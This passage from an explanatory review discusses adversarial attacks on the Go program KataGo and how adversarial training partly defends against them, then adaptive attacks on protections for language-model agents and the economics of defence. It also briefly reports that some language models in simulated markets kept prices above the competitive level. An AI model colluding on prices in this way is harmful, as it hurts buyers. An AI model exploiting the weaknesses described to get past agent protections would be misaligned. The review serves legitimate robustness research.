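| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
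| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Every other attack in the table used some kind of ring. A person who has learned to defend against one ring can easily defend against the others, but KataGo's training didn't carry over as well.

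The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research team's own summary, reports that the ring attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. The separately trained attacker in the table won 4% against the nine-round version at 4,096 positions. After nine rounds, KataGo could also beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, losing few games to them.

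The vision transformer version had learned only from its own games, so the fault probably doesn't come from one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never see a position that exposes a mistake they share. Go is also so large that a program explores only a tiny part of it, and may still be far from the equilibrium that self-play approaches in theory. Tseng and colleagues did not test other training methods that might do better, such as practising against a varied population of players.

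*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a network that combines the two designs and judges rings much more accurately. The paper tests the network against the original ring attacker. A new attacker would be a better test, because KataGo also learned to beat the original one and then lost to new ones.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18.5 points. According to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a program of that strength in practice, even with the same advantage. After losing the first game, he changed his opening and settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo fewer ways to complicate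 the position.

Shin may have won because he adapted, but three games are too few to be sure, and he said he could not count on beating KataGo with two extra stones. The expert who used the ring attack had given a KataGo bot nine stones. This suggests that knowing a program's particular fault can help more than being the best player in the world, though the comparison is rough because the versions were different.

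### Language models

An attacker in Go can choose from only a limited number of legal moves each turn, while someone attacking a language model can send it almost any text. Studies of classifiers and language models have often found that a defence that does well on a fixed set of attacks fails against testers who adapt to it.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for protections on AI agents, explains that retraining a detector on past attacks may not be enough, because the attacker always moves last and can search again for whatever the retrained detector misses. The most robust protections in its tests limited what could influence the agent's actions instead of trying to recognise malicious text. The researchers didn't repeat their runs to measure chance variation, so small differences between protections may mean little, though a single successful attack still shows that a protection can fail.

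*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that a model trained alongside an attacker that was also learning resisted several established adaptive attacks much better than the comparison models. The researchers ran those attacks with default settings, so an attacker who tuned them to this model might succeed more often.

Language models also have to respond to changing opponents when they bargain, set prices or play repeated games. Kang theorizes that reasoning models can settle close to an equilibrium, but also reviews less encouraging experiments. In repeated games, models sometimes learned to cooperate and return favours, but a different opponent or a small change in the instructions could disrupt this behaviour. Results varied widely across models and games. In simulated markets, some models kept prices above the competitive level, and the outcome depended on whether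 they could communicate and on the exact wording of their instructions.

Larger models often did better, as did models prompted to reason step by step, though developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies. But one 2026 experiment in Kang's review found that the probabilities models stated often did not match the choices they made. Better forecasting would not fix this problem, because a negotiating model could predict the other side's next offer correctly and still give the wrong reply.

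Comparing a model's results against fixed and changing opponents is also hard if a small change in the wording of its instructions affects its score as much as the change of opponent does. Suppose a model earns 60 points against a fixed opponent and 45 against one that learns. If rewording the instructions can raise or lower its score by 20 points, the opponent's learning might not be the cause of the 15-point gap. Researchers would need to repeat both matches with many versions of the instructions.

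### How an advantage can last

Despite these results, a trained model can still be useful once opponents start to adapt. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who plays ordinary Go. A model can keep some of its advantage if its developers retrain it, if opponents can't study it, if it randomizes well, or if attacking it isn't worth the effort.

Extra training cut the old ring attacker's wins against the Go program KataGo from nearly every game to almost none. A program can also retrain during a contest. Lyu and Xu note that between sessions of a 120,000-hand match against top professionals, the poker program Libratus computed new responses to the bet sizes the professionals had used most.

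How much retraining helps depends on how fast each side works. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. If both sides have the same hardware and take turns, and the defender needs 1 day to stop each new attack, the attacker needs 18 days to find the next one. The model is then open to attack 1 day in 19, or about 5% of the time. That could be acceptable for a Go server, but not for a vault that a thief needs to open only once. The calculation also assumes that the defender notices every attack immediately.

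Secrecy helps the defender, because an attacker does much worse against a program it can't experiment on. The ring attacker won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. It won only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never practised against. It won 2.5% against the vision transformer version of KataGo, until the researchers gave it access to that version and trained it further.

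But secrecy protected these programs more from the attacker's exact way of playing than from the strategy behind it. The expert on Wang and colleagues' team also beat Leela Zero, and other people used rings to beat ELF OpenGo and FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. An attacker can find a weakness in a public program and then try it on a private one with a similar design. A developer who relies on secrecy therefore needs to know how similar the model is to public ones.

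Randomizing at the minimax odds works for the guard even against an intruder who knows those odds, and randomizing seems to protect near-equilibrium poker programs and professional penalty takers in a similar way. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) applies the same approach to Fog of War chess, in which players can see only part of the board. Its program, Obscuro, sometimes takes risks that are good against a perfect player but occasionally let a very weak one win with a lucky sequence of moves.

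Randomizing protects a program only if it chooses each move with close to the right probability. The strongest Pokémon program had trained with fictitious play, but an attacker built to beat programs of similar strength did so nearly every time. In Go, choosing at random between several moves would not help KataGo if it misjudged the ring of stones in the same way after each move.

The spammer needed about 91 attempts to find a gap in the filter. If each of the 90 or so failures costs him $1 in blocked accounts, and each message that gets through earns him $5, he has to send 18 messages through the gap to break even. If the developers usually close a gap after 10 messages, he would usually lose money, so they can make spamming unprofitable by repairing gaps quickly, even if the filter is imperfect.

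Tseng and colleagues measured how much computing time attacks take. After 500 GPU days of training, their separately trained attacker won over 60% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 256 positions a move. When it searched 4,096, the attacker won only 4% after about 1,400 GPU days. Wang and colleagues think that if KataGo were trained much more against attacks, exploiting it might take an impractical amount of computing. That would protect it only from attackers who have to find their own method. The first ring attack took more than 2,000 GPU days to develop, but the expert learned it by studying game records, and anyone who reads about it can try it without that computing.
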